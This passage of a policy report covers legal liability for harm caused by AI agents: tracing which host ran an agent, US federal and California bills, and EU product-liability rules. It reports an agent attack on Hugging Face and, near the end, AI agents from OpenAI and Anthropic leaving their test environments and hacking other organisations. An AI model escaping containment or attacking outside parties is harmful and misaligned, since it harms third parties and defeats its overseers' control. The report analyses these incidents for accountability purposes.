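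None of these rules helps a victim who cannot find out whose agent caused the harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) explains that the victim sees the damage while the company hosting the model has logs tied to a customer's account, and neither can match its records to the other's. The AI platform Hugging Face detected and contained an attack by an agent in 2026, but the agent's link to OpenAI emerged only when the two companies' separate investigations connected. Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body place distinctive text, such as an unusual reference code, where the agent will read it. The model's host then searches its logs for that text within a short period. This method worked almost perfectly in tests where the operator was not trying to hide. It requires the host's cooperation and an agent that is still active, and it cannot trace agents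 whose operators run the model on their own computers.

### The law in December 2026

The United States has no federal statute on who pays when an AI agent causes harm, so most claims depend on state negligence, product liability and contract law. AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* noted in October 2026 that Congress had yet to pass any AI law. It still had not done so by early December.

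*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act, a congressional discussion draft with one Republican backer that would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. As described, it would help the car-rental firms more clearly than PocketOS, which was itself using the agent. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

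The AI LEAD Act, introduced by two senators in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems* explains that developers could be liable for defective designs and missing warnings, and deployers mainly if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. Developers could not use their terms of service to waive customers' rights. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, takes nearly the opposite approach. According to The Independent's *AI companies could soon be protected from most lawsuits under new GOP bill*, the bill would protect developers that disclose how their systems work, leaving liability with the doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use them. That is defensible for advice a professional can check, but it would be much harder to defend for an agent that acts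 while its user is asleep.

California has gone further than Congress, but mostly not on liability. AB 316 removes one defence without specifying who is liable. SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that Senator Scott Wiener, the law's sponsor, described one difference from an earlier bill as "No liability." In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, published a model bill that would go much further by making frontier developers strictly liable and voiding any contract that forced others to cover their costs. The bill would directly address Nissenbaum's complaint about ownership without liability, but it would also make developers pay for some harms that a deployer could have prevented more cheaply.

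The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It lets injured people sue under strict liability, and member states must apply it from 9 December 2026.

EU regulators may also act against companies whose agents do harm. In summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December or January. The Commission has officially said only that it requested information and is assessing the replies. Under the EU's AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

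The Act exempts some research, and the companies' agents were being tested when the incidents happened, but Bloomberg's sources say that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. On that theory, the Commission would have to show that the companies should have recognised the danger of running such tests and taken better precautions, but not that anyone at either company foresaw the particular attacks.
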